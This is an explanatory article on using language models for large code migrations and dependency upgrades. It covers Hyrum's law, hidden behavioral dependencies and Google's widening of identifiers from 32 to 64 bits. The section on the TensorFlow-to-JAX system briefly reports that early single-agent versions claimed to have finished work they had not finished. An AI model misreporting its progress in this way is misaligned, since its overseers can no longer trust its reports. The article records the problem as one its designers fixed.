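# LLM-driven code migrations and dependency upgrades across many dependents

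## What a migration is, and why unwritten behavior matters

A code migration is a change throughout an existing body of code that moves it to a new data type, library, language version, build system or processor and should leave its purpose unchanged. For example, if a company replaces Joda-Time, an older Java library for handling dates, with the date classes now built into Java, its invoices should still fall due on the same days. A dependency upgrade moves a program to a newer version of outside code it already uses. A team might edit one line of a project file so that its website resizes pictures with version 3 of a library instead of version 2. The website is a dependent of the library, as is any other program, test, data pipeline or person that relies on the library, including the owner of a nightly backup script that expects the resized pictures to have certain file names.

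In recent years Google, Amazon, Bloomberg and other companies have handed much of the editing in such projects to large language models (LLMs), which can rewrite a file from instructions in plain English. Making sure the rewritten code still works for everyone who relies on it is harder. A widely used library has many behaviors that no specification, documentation or type declaration covers, such as the order of its results, the wording of its error messages and the time it takes to respond. Programs come to rely on this unwritten behavior, usually without their developers noticing.

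### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, summed up the difficulty in a sentence that Google's book *Software Engineering at Google* (2020) made widely known: "With a sufficient number of users of an API ..." An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs.

The law came out of maintenance work. In the SE Radio podcast interview *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Wright recalled reorganizing the basic code that Google's programs use to handle files. His team edited a comment, a note to human readers that has no effect on what the program does. The edit shifted the lines below it, and a test elsewhere in the company began to fail. The test's author had pasted in an error message word for word, including the line number of the code that produced it. Wright called the pattern "The Law of Implicit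 Dependencies", but his colleague Titus Winters named it after him.

The law is unproven, and nobody could check it for every behavior of a large system. Google's book compares it to entropy because engineers can plan for it and reduce its effects but never eliminate it.

### A worked case: the order of a hash table

A hash table stores items in numbered slots. A formula called the hash function turns each item's key into a slot number, so a program can find the item without searching. If a program lists everything in the table, the items come out roughly in slot order, which is unrelated to the order in which they were added. The documentation of HashMap, Java's usual hash table, guarantees neither a particular order nor that the order will stay the same. In practice, the order stays the same for years and changes only with some major Java releases. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021),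 an engineer's account of upgrading Java across a large shared codebase, estimates that thousands of places in the code may rely on the order.

Hardly anyone relies on unwritten behavior deliberately. The account describes tests that call a method returning a HashMap and check that the items arrive in a particular order. The order is accidental, but the tests pass, so their authors have no reason to look again. Other tests depended on the order in which they ran. JUnit, the standard framework for testing Java code, did not guarantee that order, but it stayed the same, and some test suites worked only because the test that prepared the data happened to run first.

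When Java 7 changed the hash order, JUnit's maintainers gave in to their users and specified a test order that matched the old behavior. Kurt Kluever and Martin Buchholz of Google's Java team instead altered the company's copy of Java so that the order differs each time a program starts. Developers can set the random seed to reproduce a failure. If the Java team had only filed bug reports against every team with faulty code, more such code would have built up by the next upgrade. With the random order, it still had to file bugs for the tests that broke, but only once. Python and Go had both made the same change in 2012.

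Randomizing works best before dependents accumulate. *Performance Tip of the Week #93* (Kennelly, 2025) describes GoodFastHash, a hash function that Google's C++ engineers introduced with a comment reserving the right to change it. Tests came to rely on the order it produced, and some production systems used its output as permanent keys for stored data, which blocked improvements for years. Its successor mixes in a value that varies between runs, and engineers have since replaced all of the successor's internals without trouble. Google could not randomize its older hash tables all at once because too many tests and live systems relied on them, so engineers converted them one at a time and blocked new uses of the old kind. Varying the order also makes copying a table slower. Code can also come to depend on the randomness. Google's book mentions code that uses a hash table's shuffled order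 as a crude random-number generator, which would break if the order became fixed again.

### What reveals a break

The compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, catches some breaks. If a library's owners rename a function, every caller that still uses the old name fails to build, and the error message gives the file and line. This is the easiest way to learn of a problem, but it works well only in languages that check types before a program runs. Python, Ruby and JavaScript don't, and Wright, in *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of the Google book, calls them extra difficult to maintain for that reason. Even in a strictly typed language, the compiler reports no error if a function starts returning its results in a different order. A change that leaves dependents compiling but acting differently is called a behavioral breaking change.

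An existing test may catch them. The copied line number and the hash order were both found this way, and library owners can cause such failures on purpose before they change anything. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes how libc++, a widely used version of the C++ standard library, does this for sorting. Its ordinary sort function does not promise any order for items that compare as equal, but the order was stable enough that Google found a couple of thousand tests relying on it. The library's maintainers wanted to ship a faster algorithm, so they added a debugging mode that shuffles the items before each sort. A team can use this mode to find and fix its hidden reliance, then adopt the new algorithm later with much less risk.

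A test can do this only if somebody wrote one that exercises the behavior. Under a Google policy that its engineers call the Beyoncé Rule, the infrastructure team is not to blame if its change causes an outage that no test in the company's shared testing system caught. Dependents who care about a behavior must therefore record it in a test. The policy suits a single company, but the users of a public service have no shared test system, so their reliance on a behavior may come to light only when something fails in production.

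That happened to Cloudflare in January 2026. The company runs 1.1.1.1, a public Domain Name System (DNS) service, which turns names such as www.example.com into numerical addresses. An answer may include an alias, which states that one name stands for another, and the address of the second name. Neuteboom's *What came first* describes how Cloudflare's engineers rewrote a few lines to save memory, after which aliases sometimes came after the address instead of before it. Most client programs still worked, but a lookup function in glibc, the C library found on most Linux machines, did not. It reads the answer once from top to bottom and skips any address whose name it is not yet looking for, so it reached the alias too late and treated the answer as empty. The change also sent three models of Cisco network switch into a loop of restarts.

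The change had been in Cloudflare's testing environment since December 10. No test there checked the order, because the 1987 standard is ambiguous about it. The global release began late on January 7 and had reached 90% of servers by 17:40 the next day. Cloudflare declared an incident 39 minutes later and finished reversing the change at 19:55.

Some specialists had known of the danger for a decade. Vixie (2015) wrote to the mailing list of the group that maintains the DNS standards that over a billion installed clients would fail on such an answer. Cloudflare restored the old order and sought to make it official. *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Message Sections* (Abley and Neuteboom, 2026) proposes an amendment to the standard, and was still a draft when it was revised in August. As with JUnit, the remedy is to write the behavior down because too many dependents already treat it as specified.

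### Why the number of dependents matters

Suppose a library's owners plan to change one behavior, and each of the library's N dependents relies on that behavior with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that nothing breaks is (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.001, that chance is 99% with 10 dependents, 50% with about 693, about 37% with 1,000, and below 1% with 5,000. A small project can therefore change its unwritten behavior for years without hearing a complaint, while almost any such change to a popular one will probably break some dependent.

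N is also larger than the number of direct callers. If a library lists a hash table's contents in a network message, the receiving program may come to rely on their order without ever using the table itself.

Independence is the weak assumption here. Programmers copy existing code when they write new code, as Wright observes, and they copy its reliance on unwritten behavior too. Dependents also share components. Many of the programs that failed during Cloudflare's incident called the same function in glibc, rather than each misreading the DNS standard. A clearer case came in January 2023, when GitHub upgraded the software that packs source files into downloadable archives. The files inside were identical, but the compressed bytes differed slightly. Many build systems detect tampering by comparing each download with a recorded checksum, a number computed from a file's bytes, so they rejected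 the new archives. According to *How GitHub's upgrade broke Bazel builds* (2023), most projects that use the build tool Bazel fetch at least some of their dependencies through rules of this form, and a huge number of them broke at once.

In *Git archive checksums may change* (2023), GitHub noted that it had never guaranteed those checksums, but it reversed the change anyway. Three weeks later, in *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes*, it promised to keep the archives byte-for-byte identical for at least a year and to give six months' notice of any change after that. It also admitted that it had not always made its position clear.

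Shared reliance makes breakage less frequent but more widespread. Suppose 1,000 dependents reach a behavior only through ten helper libraries, with a hundred dependents per helper, and each helper relies on the behavior with probability 0.001. The average number of broken dependents is still one, as before. But the chance that nothing breaks is now 99% instead of 37%, and each helper that breaks also breaks its hundred dependents. Testing a change on a sample of dependents first is more likely to catch this kind of failure, because a sample of fifty will almost certainly include one of the hundred but will probably miss a single isolated failure.

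In practice nobody knows p beforehand. It varies enormously between behaviors, and a real migration changes many of them at once.

### Large migrations before language models

The first step in a migration is finding the dependents, and how hard that is depends on where a company keeps its code. Google keeps most of its code in a monorepo, a single shared repository in which an engineer can search for every internal user of a function. A tool called Kythe indexes the links between pieces of code, so a program can look up all the callers of a function or all the types derived from a given type. When code is spread across many repositories, no single change can update all of it at once. Authors of public libraries cannot see most of their dependents, so they have to signal risk through version numbers.

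Repository layout also affects who does the work. Under a rule Google adopted in 2012, the team that changes a piece of shared infrastructure must move its internal users to the new version itself or make the update compatible with the old one, so a few specialists learn the problem once. At Bloomberg, whose code sits in thousands of repositories, a central team usually handled low-priority migrations by publishing instructions and a list of common questions and asking every other team to do its own migration. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* that each team then ran into the same awkward cases separately.

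Engineers wrote rules to make the edits. Plain search-and-replace is dangerous because the same word may be a function in one place and a variable or part of a comment in another. A compiler tells these apart by first turning the text into a syntax tree, in which a function call, for example, is a node with its arguments as branches. A rule that works on the tree can change every call to a given function and leave everything else alone. *Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR* (Wright, Jasper and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that does this for Google's C++ code. It combines the compiler framework Clang, which analyzes the code, with MapReduce, Google's system for spreading a job over many machines. Google's engineers have a rule of thumb that learning the tools is quicker than editing by hand once a change needs more than 500 edits.

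Similar tools outside Google include OpenRewrite, best known for its work on Java, and PolyglotPiranha, which Uber uses. *SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of PolyglotPiranha replacing one Python encryption library with another. Each rule pairs a pattern to match with its replacement, and placeholders in the pattern stand for whatever variable names a program uses. The first rule replaces the old library's import line. That edit triggers a second rule, limited to the same file, which rewrites the line that creates the encryption object. A third rule then updates the calls that encrypt data.

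At Google, a large-scale change is one logical change too big to submit in one piece. The version-control system may not handle thousands of files at once, and someone will always have edited one of them in the meantime. A program called Rosie therefore splits the change into small parts along the boundaries of projects and their owners. It runs every test that depends on each part's files, directly or through other code, then sends the part to a reviewer and submits it. Most parts affect fewer than a thousand of the company's millions of tests. Old and new code have to coexist during the change, so engineers use aliases and small functions that pass calls from the old name to the new one.

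Wright reports that Rosie produces thousands of changes a day and that a few dozen engineers support tens of thousands of others. Some of that speed comes from lighter review and testing. Code owners tended to approve these changes with little scrutiny, so Google now sends most of them to a single expert, a "global approver", whose tools accept every edit that fits the expected pattern. Rosie also ignores tests that have recently passed and failed at random. Wright acknowledges that ignoring them could let a real fault through but reports that this very rarely happens. However, most of these changes had almost no effect on what the code did, so the same record would be weaker evidence about a migration that replaces one library's behavior with another's.

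### Where rules run out

Rules suit changes that look much the same everywhere. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) reports that Google's older tools were limited in handling code with a complex structure, such as an interface whose users are spread over several components and whose tests must change along with it. An engineer can write a rule for any one of these situations, but writing and maintaining rules for all of them can take more work than making the edits by hand. Sometimes there is no reliable pattern for a rule to match. When Google widened its advertising identifiers from 32 to 64 bits, many of them were declared as ordinary integers, so their type did not distinguish them from other numbers.

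A language model can work from a looser description. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) shows the general form of Google's prompts, which state a task and then list a few rules in plain English. The model adapts these instructions to the code around each location. In one Google demonstration, engineers asked only for a new type in a class's constructor (the code that sets up a new object), and the model also corrected the stored field and the places that used it. Most of the rest of the process still used older methods, with indexes and syntax trees to find the locations and compilers and tests to check the results.

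Ramos and colleagues list unwanted formatting changes, subtle errors of meaning, and inconsistent treatment of similar cases as drawbacks of this flexibility. They add that a direct edit leaves no rule that a developer could inspect or run again. Their system therefore asks a model for examples of a migration, tests them, and uses an agent (a model working in a loop with tools) to help turn them into PolyglotPiranha rules. Across nine migrations between Python libraries, it averaged 87 tested examples per migration and derived correct rules for 61.6% of those examples on the first attempt.

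Their encryption example also shows that an edit can look correct and still break something users rely on. The old library's format includes a timestamp and an authentication code. The replacement code writes neither, so the new program cannot open files that the old one encrypted. The tests that Ramos and colleagues favor for such a program encrypt a file, decrypt it and compare the result with the original. Both versions pass, so the tests do not reveal that users can no longer open their old files. Those users have the same problem whether a rule or a model made the edit.

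More capable models do not remove this difficulty, because some of the missing information is not in the source code. Corchero and colleagues point out, for example, that the code does not show which version of Python runs in production or which scripts people still use. Bloomberg's engineers switched to a stronger model during their project, so they let it do more of the rewriting. They used conventional software for the checking throughout, and changed the checks only by adding more.

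## How Google changed identifiers from 32 to 64 bits

Programs use numbers called identifiers to tell one customer, order or advertisement from another. Google Ads has dozens of kinds, including ones for users, merchants and campaigns. Its engineers originally stored them as 32-bit integers, which cannot go above 2,147,483,647. As the number of identifiers grew, Nikolov and Taneja report, Google realized that it would run out much sooner than expected. Switching to 64-bit integers, which go up to about 9.2 quintillion, would solve the problem. But the identifiers appeared in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files, and Google expected that making the change by hand would take many years of engineering work.

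*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers used a language model to help widen 39 identifiers from 32 to 64 bits. The paper explains the work with an imaginary online toy store, which keeps a record of each toy's number (`toy_id`), its price, and whether it is in stock. A schema lists these fields and their types using protocol buffers, Google's usual format for data that programs store or send to each other. A compiler uses the schema to generate code in each language the store uses, including a Java method, `getToyId`, that returns the toy's number.

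If an engineer changes `int32` to `int64` in the schema, `getToyId` returns a `long`, Java's 64-bit integer type, to every caller. Some callers then fail to build. For example, the compiler rejects `int toyId = toy.getToyId()` because a `long` may not fit in an `int`. Other callers still build even if they mishandle large numbers, so the compiler's errors identify only some of the code that needs to change.

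### The manual attempt

About three years before the paper, Google's developers changed one identifier from 32 to 64 bits by hand. They searched the whole codebase with regular expressions such as `getToyId` and `set_toy_id`, then read the results and edited the Java, C++ and Dart code. The job took around two years, including a careful release.

A text search for `toy_id` also matches an unrelated field called `toy_id_processed`, as well as lines that may need no edit because they pass the identifier to a function that already accepts a `long`. It misses variables with different names that hold the same number, and constants such as 31 that are correct only for 32-bit numbers. Developers had to look for these themselves, update the tests, start the test runs and investigate each failure. Ziftci and colleagues write that the work was tedious and stressful, with hundreds to thousands of changes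 for a single identifier.

### Finding the references

The newer system starts from Kythe, an index that stores definitions and their uses as a graph covering several programming languages. Kythe grew out of an index that Google built for its own codebase. The graph matters for an identifier in a schema because almost no program mentions the schema, and programs instead call the generated code, which has a different name in each language.

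Kythe's *Indexing Generated Code* explains how the graph links schema items to the code generated from them. When the protocol buffer compiler generates a C++ file, it can also write a small companion file that records which stretch of the generated text came from which schema item. The C++ indexer reads the companion file and adds a link from the schema item to the generated code. A search that starts at `toy_id` can follow that link and then find every use of the generated C++ function. Because the search follows links instead of matching names, it no longer picks up `toy_id_processed` by mistake. The same method works for any other language whose generator and indexer support it.

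The system first collects the direct references, the lines that read or set `toy_id`. Next it collects whatever refers to or contains those lines, such as the method around a call to `getToyId`. Then it collects whatever refers to or contains that method, such as a test that calls it, and so on to a distance of five.

Ziftci and colleagues stopped there because the list grows quickly and the extra locations are rarely relevant. If each location has eight others referring to it, the fifth step adds 32,768 locations and a sixth would add 262,144. Because of this limit, the system can miss code that receives the identifier through a long chain of other functions. Kythe itself may also lack some links, since its designers prefer incomplete data to incorrect data. The search cannot distinguish a missing link from code that does not use the identifier.

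The search may find the right area but return the wrong line. In one of the toy store's tests, it finds the line that sets the toy's identifier from a variable, but the edit belongs two lines earlier, where the variable gets its value. An analysis that traces values through the program could find the exact line, but Ziftci and colleagues judged that it would take too many resources to run and maintain across code that thousands of developers had written in different styles. Instead, they gave the model the whole file and relied on it to find the right place nearby.

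### Sorting the locations

The search deliberately returns more than anyone needs to change, so the next step sorts the results into four categories:

- **Not migrated:** the location certainly still needs work. If a test sets a toy's identifier to −5, for instance, a simple pattern can tell that the value fits in 32 bits and that nobody has updated the test yet.
- **Irrelevant:** the location certainly needs no change. This covers the opening lines of classes and methods, and tests that already use a number too big for 32 bits.
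- **Relevant:** the location uses the identifier, but the patterns cannot tell whether it needs an edit.
- **Left over:** the location fits none of the other categories, so a developer has to look at it.

The model receives the locations in the "not migrated" and "relevant" categories. Developers record their category choices for the left-over locations in the system's configuration, and the next run applies them. The system runs every night until no locations remain, and each run updates the list to reflect other people's code changes since the day before.

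### The prompt and the three attempts

The model was a version of Gemini that Google had trained further on its own code and on records of engineering work, such as code reviews and repairs of failed builds. Ziftci and colleagues used one fixed version throughout, without training it for this migration, and wrote a short prompt for each language.

The Java prompt states that `toy_id` should be a `long` and instructs the model to update the code and its references. The model must also update the tests with identifiers larger than 10,000,000,000, so that 1 becomes 10,000,000,001, and keep negative identifiers negative. Comments in the file mark the lines that the search found, but the model may edit other lines too.

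This flexibility was useful. In one test, the identifier appeared both as a number and inside the text of an expected database query, and the model changed both. In another, the system marked three lines that used the same variable, but the model changed only the line that set the variable's starting value. When a test generated a random `int`, the model replaced the call with one that generates a random `long`.

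The model can give different answers to the same request, so the system tries each file three times. It discards the attempts that fail its checks and picks one of the rest at random. If all three pass but only one handles old identifiers correctly, the system has a one-in-three chance of choosing it.

### The six checks

The system runs its checks from the cheapest to the most expensive and stops at the first failure:

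1. **Completion:** did the model return an answer at all? It may not if a server is down, the project has used up its quota, or the file is too large.
2. **Whitespace:** did the model change anything besides spacing?
3. **Parsing:** is the new file valid code, and does its syntax tree differ from the old one?
4. **Necessity:** the system shows the model the file before and after the edit and asks whether the change was needed. If the model answers no, the system drops the edit.
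5. **Build:** does the code still compile?
6. **Tests:** do the regression tests, which fail when behavior that used to work changes, still pass?

Running the checks in this order saves computing time, because reading a file takes far less than building a program and running its tests. The first three checks remove empty or pointless edits, such as those that only rearrange line breaks. The fourth uses the same model that made the edit, so it may repeat the model's mistake, and only the sixth runs the program.

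If every attempt at a file fails, a developer edits it by hand. Nikolov and Taneja describe a variant in which the system sends the error message from a failed build or test back to the model and asks for a repair, which often works. In both accounts, a developer reviews each change that passes, then sends it to the code's owners for approval.

### A change that compiles and is still wrong

Suppose the toy store marks every toy made after 2024 by setting the first of the 32 bits in its identifier to 1, and shows a "new" badge on those toys. Java uses the first bit for the sign, so the marked toys have negative identifiers such as −5. A short method checks for the mark:

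```java
static boolean isNew(int id) {
  return (id >>> 31) == 1;
}
```

The operator `>>>` moves the bits of a number to the right and fills the empty places with zeros. A shift of 31 places pushes out everything except the first bit, so the result is 1 for −5 and 0 for any positive `int`. (The version that Ziftci and colleagues print takes a `long` and uses `>>`, which fills the empty places with copies of the sign bit. It turns −5 into −1 and so returns false even before the migration.)

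After the schema change, the program no longer compiles, because `getToyId` returns a `long` that is passed to a method expecting an `int`. The obvious repair is to change `int id` to `long id`, and the program builds again. But the code still shifts by 31 places, and the first bit is now 63 places from the end. For −5, the shift leaves 33 ones, which is 8,589,934,591 instead of 1, so the toy loses its badge. For 3,000,000,000, an ordinary new identifier without the mark, the shift leaves 1, so the toy gains a badge it should not have.

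| Identifier in the test | Correct answer | Answer after changing only the type | Does the test catch the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | true | false | Yes |
| 1 | false | false | No |
| 3,000,000,000 | false | true | Yes |
| 10,000,000,001 | false | false | No |
| −10,000,000,005 | true | false | Yes |

Among positive numbers, the method gives the wrong answer for exactly those from 2,147,483,648 to 4,294,967,295. If the store numbers its unmarked toys in order, these are the first 2.1 billion identifiers it will issue after the old range runs out. The prompt asks for test values above 10,000,000,000, which are too large to expose the error. Random values would rarely expose it either, because a random 64-bit number falls in the affected range only about once in 8.6 billion tries.

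The rule about negative numbers helps more. A test that uses −5 will fail whether the model keeps that value or replaces it with a large negative one. The system then rejects the edit, and either the model on another attempt or a developer has to find the real fault. But if the store's tests use only positive identifiers, the faulty method passes all six checks. A person may still notice the 31 during review, or the model may already have corrected it, since its prompt included the whole file.

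The instruction to replace test values has another drawback. The toy with identifier 1 will still be in the database after the migration, but a test that used to check it now checks 10,000,000,001. It would be safer to keep the old values and add new ones on both sides of each boundary: 2,147,483,647 and 2,147,483,648, then 4,294,967,295 and 4,294,967,296. Java converts an `int` to a `long` automatically, so many of the old tests would compile unedited. Running them against the new code before changing them would show whether existing identifiers still work.

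The fix is to shift by 63 places, and engineers could make it before they widen the type. When the number is an `int`, Java uses only the lowest five bits of the shift distance, according to the Java coding rules from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. A shift of 63 then works as a shift of 31, so the corrected line gives the right answer at both widths. SEI advises against relying on this and recommends keeping the distance within the range of the type. The test `id < 0` needs no shift and works at both widths, because a negative number stays negative when its type gets wider.

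### What the study measured

Over twelve months, the three developers submitted 595 changes for the 39 identifiers, and 306 people from 149 teams reviewed them. The model wrote the first version of 443 changes, or 74.45%, and developers wrote the other 152 entirely by hand. Developers edited 229 of the model's changes, slightly more than half, and submitted the other 214, or 36% of all changes, exactly as the model wrote them.

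Ziftci and colleagues also counted edits by the character, using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. They counted 93,574 edits and credit 69.46% of them to the model. This count is a better measure of typing than of difficulty. Turning 1 into `10000000001L` in a test counts as 11 edits, whereas changing the shift from 31 to 63 counts as two.

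The method also credits the model with text that people later removed. It counts the model's edits by comparing the original file with the model's version, then counts human edits by comparing the model's version with the submitted one. If the model edits 100 characters and a developer undoes 40 of them, the model is credited with 100 of 140 edits, or 71%, although only 60 of its edits remain in the submitted file.

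Nikolov and Taneja's earlier account of the same effort gives a higher figure, 80%, but for a different measure, the share of "code modifications" in the submitted changes that were written by AI. They do not define what counts as one modification. In their account, an engineer used Kythe, code search and custom scripts to draw up a fairly tight list of locations for the model to work from. The later system searched to distance five, and its figure covers everything the developers had to do for each identifier, including changes in which the model had no part. The two percentages therefore do not show that the model got worse or better.

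| Figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Nikolov and Taneja | Code modifications in submitted changes that AI wrote |
| More than 75% | Nikolov and Taneja | AI-generated character edits that reached the codebase, averaged over this and other migrations |
| 74.45% | Ziftci and colleagues | Submitted changes that the model started, including those that people edited afterwards |
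| 69.46% | Ziftci and colleagues | Character edits credited to the model |
| 35.97% | Ziftci and colleagues | Submitted changes that no developer edited |

Both accounts report a 50% saving in time, as estimated by the engineers who did the work. Nobody timed them, and there was no comparison group doing similar migrations without the model. The three developers had also helped shape the system through their feedback, which may have made them more favorable to it. Besides the model, they credited the better list of references, the automatic test runs and the nightly updates, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the model.

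Three identifiers account for two-thirds of all the character edits, and the two largest, which the paper calls ID-30 and ID-32, account for half. ID-30 required changes to 418 files and ID-32 to 392, in five programming languages. By contrast, ID-39 needed 23 character edits in a single file. The developers began with small identifiers and did more by hand while they were learning to use the system, so the model's share of the edits was low for some of the easiest cases, compared with 71.8% for ID-30.

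These figures all measure effort. Ziftci and colleagues do not report how many faults appeared after release, so their results do not show how often a submitted change altered something a dependent relied on.

### What the developers still did by hand

The model's limitations caused some of the manual work. It was trained on too little Dart, which Google uses mainly for apps and web pages, so people did more of the editing for identifiers with a lot of Dart code. Some files were too long for its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Sometimes it only reformatted a file, added a comment or made an unrelated change. Developers liked being able to retry after a failure, but they could not tell how many attempts were worthwhile before making the edit themselves.

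If a project's tests were already failing for an unrelated reason, the sixth check failed too, however good the edit was, so the developers also had to ask the owners to repair their tests first.

Stored expected outputs, which Google calls goldens, caused a different delay. A golden usually belongs to a characterization test, which records a program's current output and fails if that output changes. In the toy store, a golden might hold the full text of a toy's web page. If the model changes the toy's identifier in the test from −5 to −10,000,000,005, the page changes too, and the comparison fails even though nothing is wrong. The migration system could not run the special tools that update goldens, so developers did the updates by hand.

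That step needs care, because the tool saves whatever the program now produces as the new expected output. Suppose the faulty `isNew` method has also removed the badge from the page. If the developer notices only the expected change to the identifier and accepts the update, the test will from then on require the badge to be missing.

### Identifiers in stored data and messages

For references beyond distance five, Google relied on the owning teams' regression tests and, in some cases, on a slow release. The index also misses some uses of an identifier, however many steps the search takes, because it records links between pieces of code and identifiers often leave the code. One program writes an identifier to a file, a database or a network message, and another reads it later without calling any function the two share.

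Protocol buffers handle part of this problem. The *Language Guide (proto 3)* lists changing `int32` to `int64` as conditionally safe in the usual binary format. New programs can read old data, but an old program that receives a number too large for `int32` keeps only the lowest 32 bits and reports no error. It reads 3,000,000,000 as −1,294,967,296, which in the toy store would look like a toy with the "new" mark. It reads 10,000,000,001 as 1,410,065,409, which may well be another toy's identifier, in which case a price update would change the wrong record.

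The guide therefore recommends that engineers first change the schema but continue to issue only numbers that fit in 32 bits. They can start using larger numbers once every program that reads the data has the new schema. If a company has published the schema to outsiders, the guide generally advises against the change, because the company cannot tell when everyone else has updated.

Even inside one company, the switch never happens everywhere at once. Protocol Buffers' *Proto Best Practices* warns that one side of a connection may return to an older version after both have updated, and it advises engineers almost never to change a field's type. Once a database contains identifiers too large for 32 bits, returning to a program with the old schema will truncate them again. Google can therefore safely reverse the migration only until it issues the first such identifier, which may be long after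 the code change.

Text formats such as JSON, which is common on the web, behave differently. According to Protocol Buffers' *ProtoJSON Format*, the standard conversion to JSON writes a 32-bit integer as a plain number and a 64-bit integer as text in quotation marks. The quotation marks prevent many JSON readers from losing precision with whole numbers above 2^53, about 9 quadrillion. But they also mean that changing the type changes the output, even for small identifiers. For example, `"toyId": 7` becomes `"toyId": "7"`.

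Readers that follow the specification accept both forms, but others may not. Suppose a JavaScript page adds 1 to the identifier to find the next toy. With the number 7 it gets 8, but with the text "7" it gets "71". The page still loads, and the program that produced the JSON passes its own tests unless one of them checks the exact text. Delaying large identifiers does not prevent this failure, because it affects every identifier once the new schema goes live. To find affected readers beforehand, engineers would have to search for the JSON field name as plain text, much as they did in the manual migration, and that works only for code they can see.

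The two largest identifiers, ID-30 and ID-32, affected so many teams that the code's owners had to be involved before release. They rolled out the changes slowly and watched for side effects, without help from the migration system. The other 37 identifiers were small and local enough that the developers typically finished them without this extra work.

### What has changed since 2024

The weaknesses in Dart, the short context window and the pointless edits were limitations of a 2024 model, which Ziftci and colleagues kept fixed for the whole study. They note that later versions of Gemini can take in much longer files. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026), in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, still list the identifier work among Google's AI-assisted migrations, alongside moves to newer date and testing libraries, but describe a different kind of system for the hardest cases.

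*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites machine-learning models for a different software framework, often thousands of lines at a time. One agent plans the work in steps of no more than a few hundred new lines each. Another groups the steps and assigns them. A third writes the code, builds it, runs the tests and repairs what fails. Earlier versions with a single agent sometimes reported that they had finished when they had not, so the system now adds a prompt that tells the coding agent to check its work against the task. On large models from YouTube, the migration was 6.4 to 8 times faster than by hand.

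The new system no longer uses the model that the 2024 design was built around, but it still uses Kythe to find dependencies. The agents could search the files themselves, but a lookup in Kythe's index is fast, takes little compute and returns the same result every time.

An agent that repairs its own code would save the toy store's developers much of the work after a failed build or test. But if the only identifier in the tests were 10,000,000,001, the tests would pass and the agent would have nothing to repair. A stronger model is more likely to notice the 31 without a failing test, and it could write the missing test for 3,000,000,000. To write the right test for −5, it would need to know that the store uses negative identifiers to mark new toys. In this example, a comment or the method's name might reveal that. When the only evidence is in the database or another team's program, someone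 has to look there.

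## Replacing a library when its successor behaves differently

When a company replaces a library, the new one may lack a class the old one had, or do something slightly different under the same name. Google had this problem when it moved from Joda-Time to Java's own date classes, and again when it moved machine-learning models from the TensorFlow framework to JAX. In both projects a language model wrote most of the new code, but it needed information about how the libraries differ.

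### Moving to java.time in pieces

Java's own date classes are in the `java.time` package. Google's code still contained thousands of uses of Joda-Time, and many of them needed only a simple substitution. For example, both libraries have a `Duration` class, and a call to Joda-Time's `Duration.millis()` becomes `Duration.ofMillis()` in `java.time`.

Dates also pass between files, which makes the work harder to divide. If an engineer changes a public method to return a java.time instant (a point in time) instead of a Joda-Time one, every caller has to change. Google could not change thousands of places at once, and the teams that owned the code did not always have time to review changes. Nikolov and colleagues describe a system that starts with directories whose owners have reviewers available. It uses the Kythe index to map how Joda-Time types pass between files, then groups the linked files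 into clusters. The simplest changes involve files that use Joda-Time only internally, but a widely used interface can link hundreds of files.

Where possible, the system puts a whole cluster into one prompt, because the model retains nothing between requests. If one file calls a method in another and the two are in separate prompts, the model cannot determine whether that method already returns the new type, so it might add an unnecessary conversion or omit a necessary one. Engineers could instead include the already migrated files in later prompts, but Gemini's context window was large enough to hold many whole clusters. The system then builds the code, runs the tests and sends any failures back to the model.

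Some migrated code has to call code that nobody is ready to migrate. Suppose an online shop's ordering code has moved to java.time but its delivery code still uses Joda-Time. The ordering code needs a function to convert its java.time instant to a Joda-Time one before passing it on. Google gave the model a class of ready-made conversion functions so that it would not write its own. Once the delivery code has moved too, engineers can remove the conversion.

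A conversion function can lose information. Joda-Time stores instants to the millisecond and java.time to the nanosecond. If the ordering code uses java.time and passes 12:00:00.123456 to delivery code that still uses Joda-Time, it will later get back 12:00:00.123. A check that the two times are equal will fail, although it always passed when both sides used Joda-Time. A test that uses only whole seconds will not reveal the problem.

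### An interval without its end

Joda-Time has an `Interval` class for a stretch of time between two instants, but java.time has no counterpart. Google's guideline was to use `Range<Instant>` instead. `Range` comes from Google's own collections library and works with any ordered values. The prompt included a warning that the two are not interchangeable and that a fully compatible range must be "closed-open".

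That term means that the range includes its start and excludes its end, which is how Joda-Time's *Interval* defines every interval. A `Range` can include or exclude either end, so the programmer has to choose. Suppose the shop counts its orders by the hour, and one order arrives at exactly 10:00:

| Kind of range | Does 9:00–10:00 contain the order? | Does 10:00–11:00 contain it? | Times counted |
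|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-open, like `Interval` | No | Yes | 1 |
| Closed, including both ends | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Both versions compile, and a test with random order times will probably pass, because only about one order in 3.6 million falls exactly on the hour, to the millisecond. But many programs store a date without a time as midnight. If the shop does this and reports sales by day, every order falls on a boundary and counts toward two days' totals.

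Even with the right kind of range, a migration can choose the wrong method. Joda-Time's `overlaps` returns false for 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 because they share no instant. The `Range` method that looks most like a replacement, `isConnected`, returns true for two closed-open ranges that merely touch. A booking system that used it to detect clashes would start refusing back-to-back appointments. The correct replacement must also check that the intersection of the two ranges is not empty.

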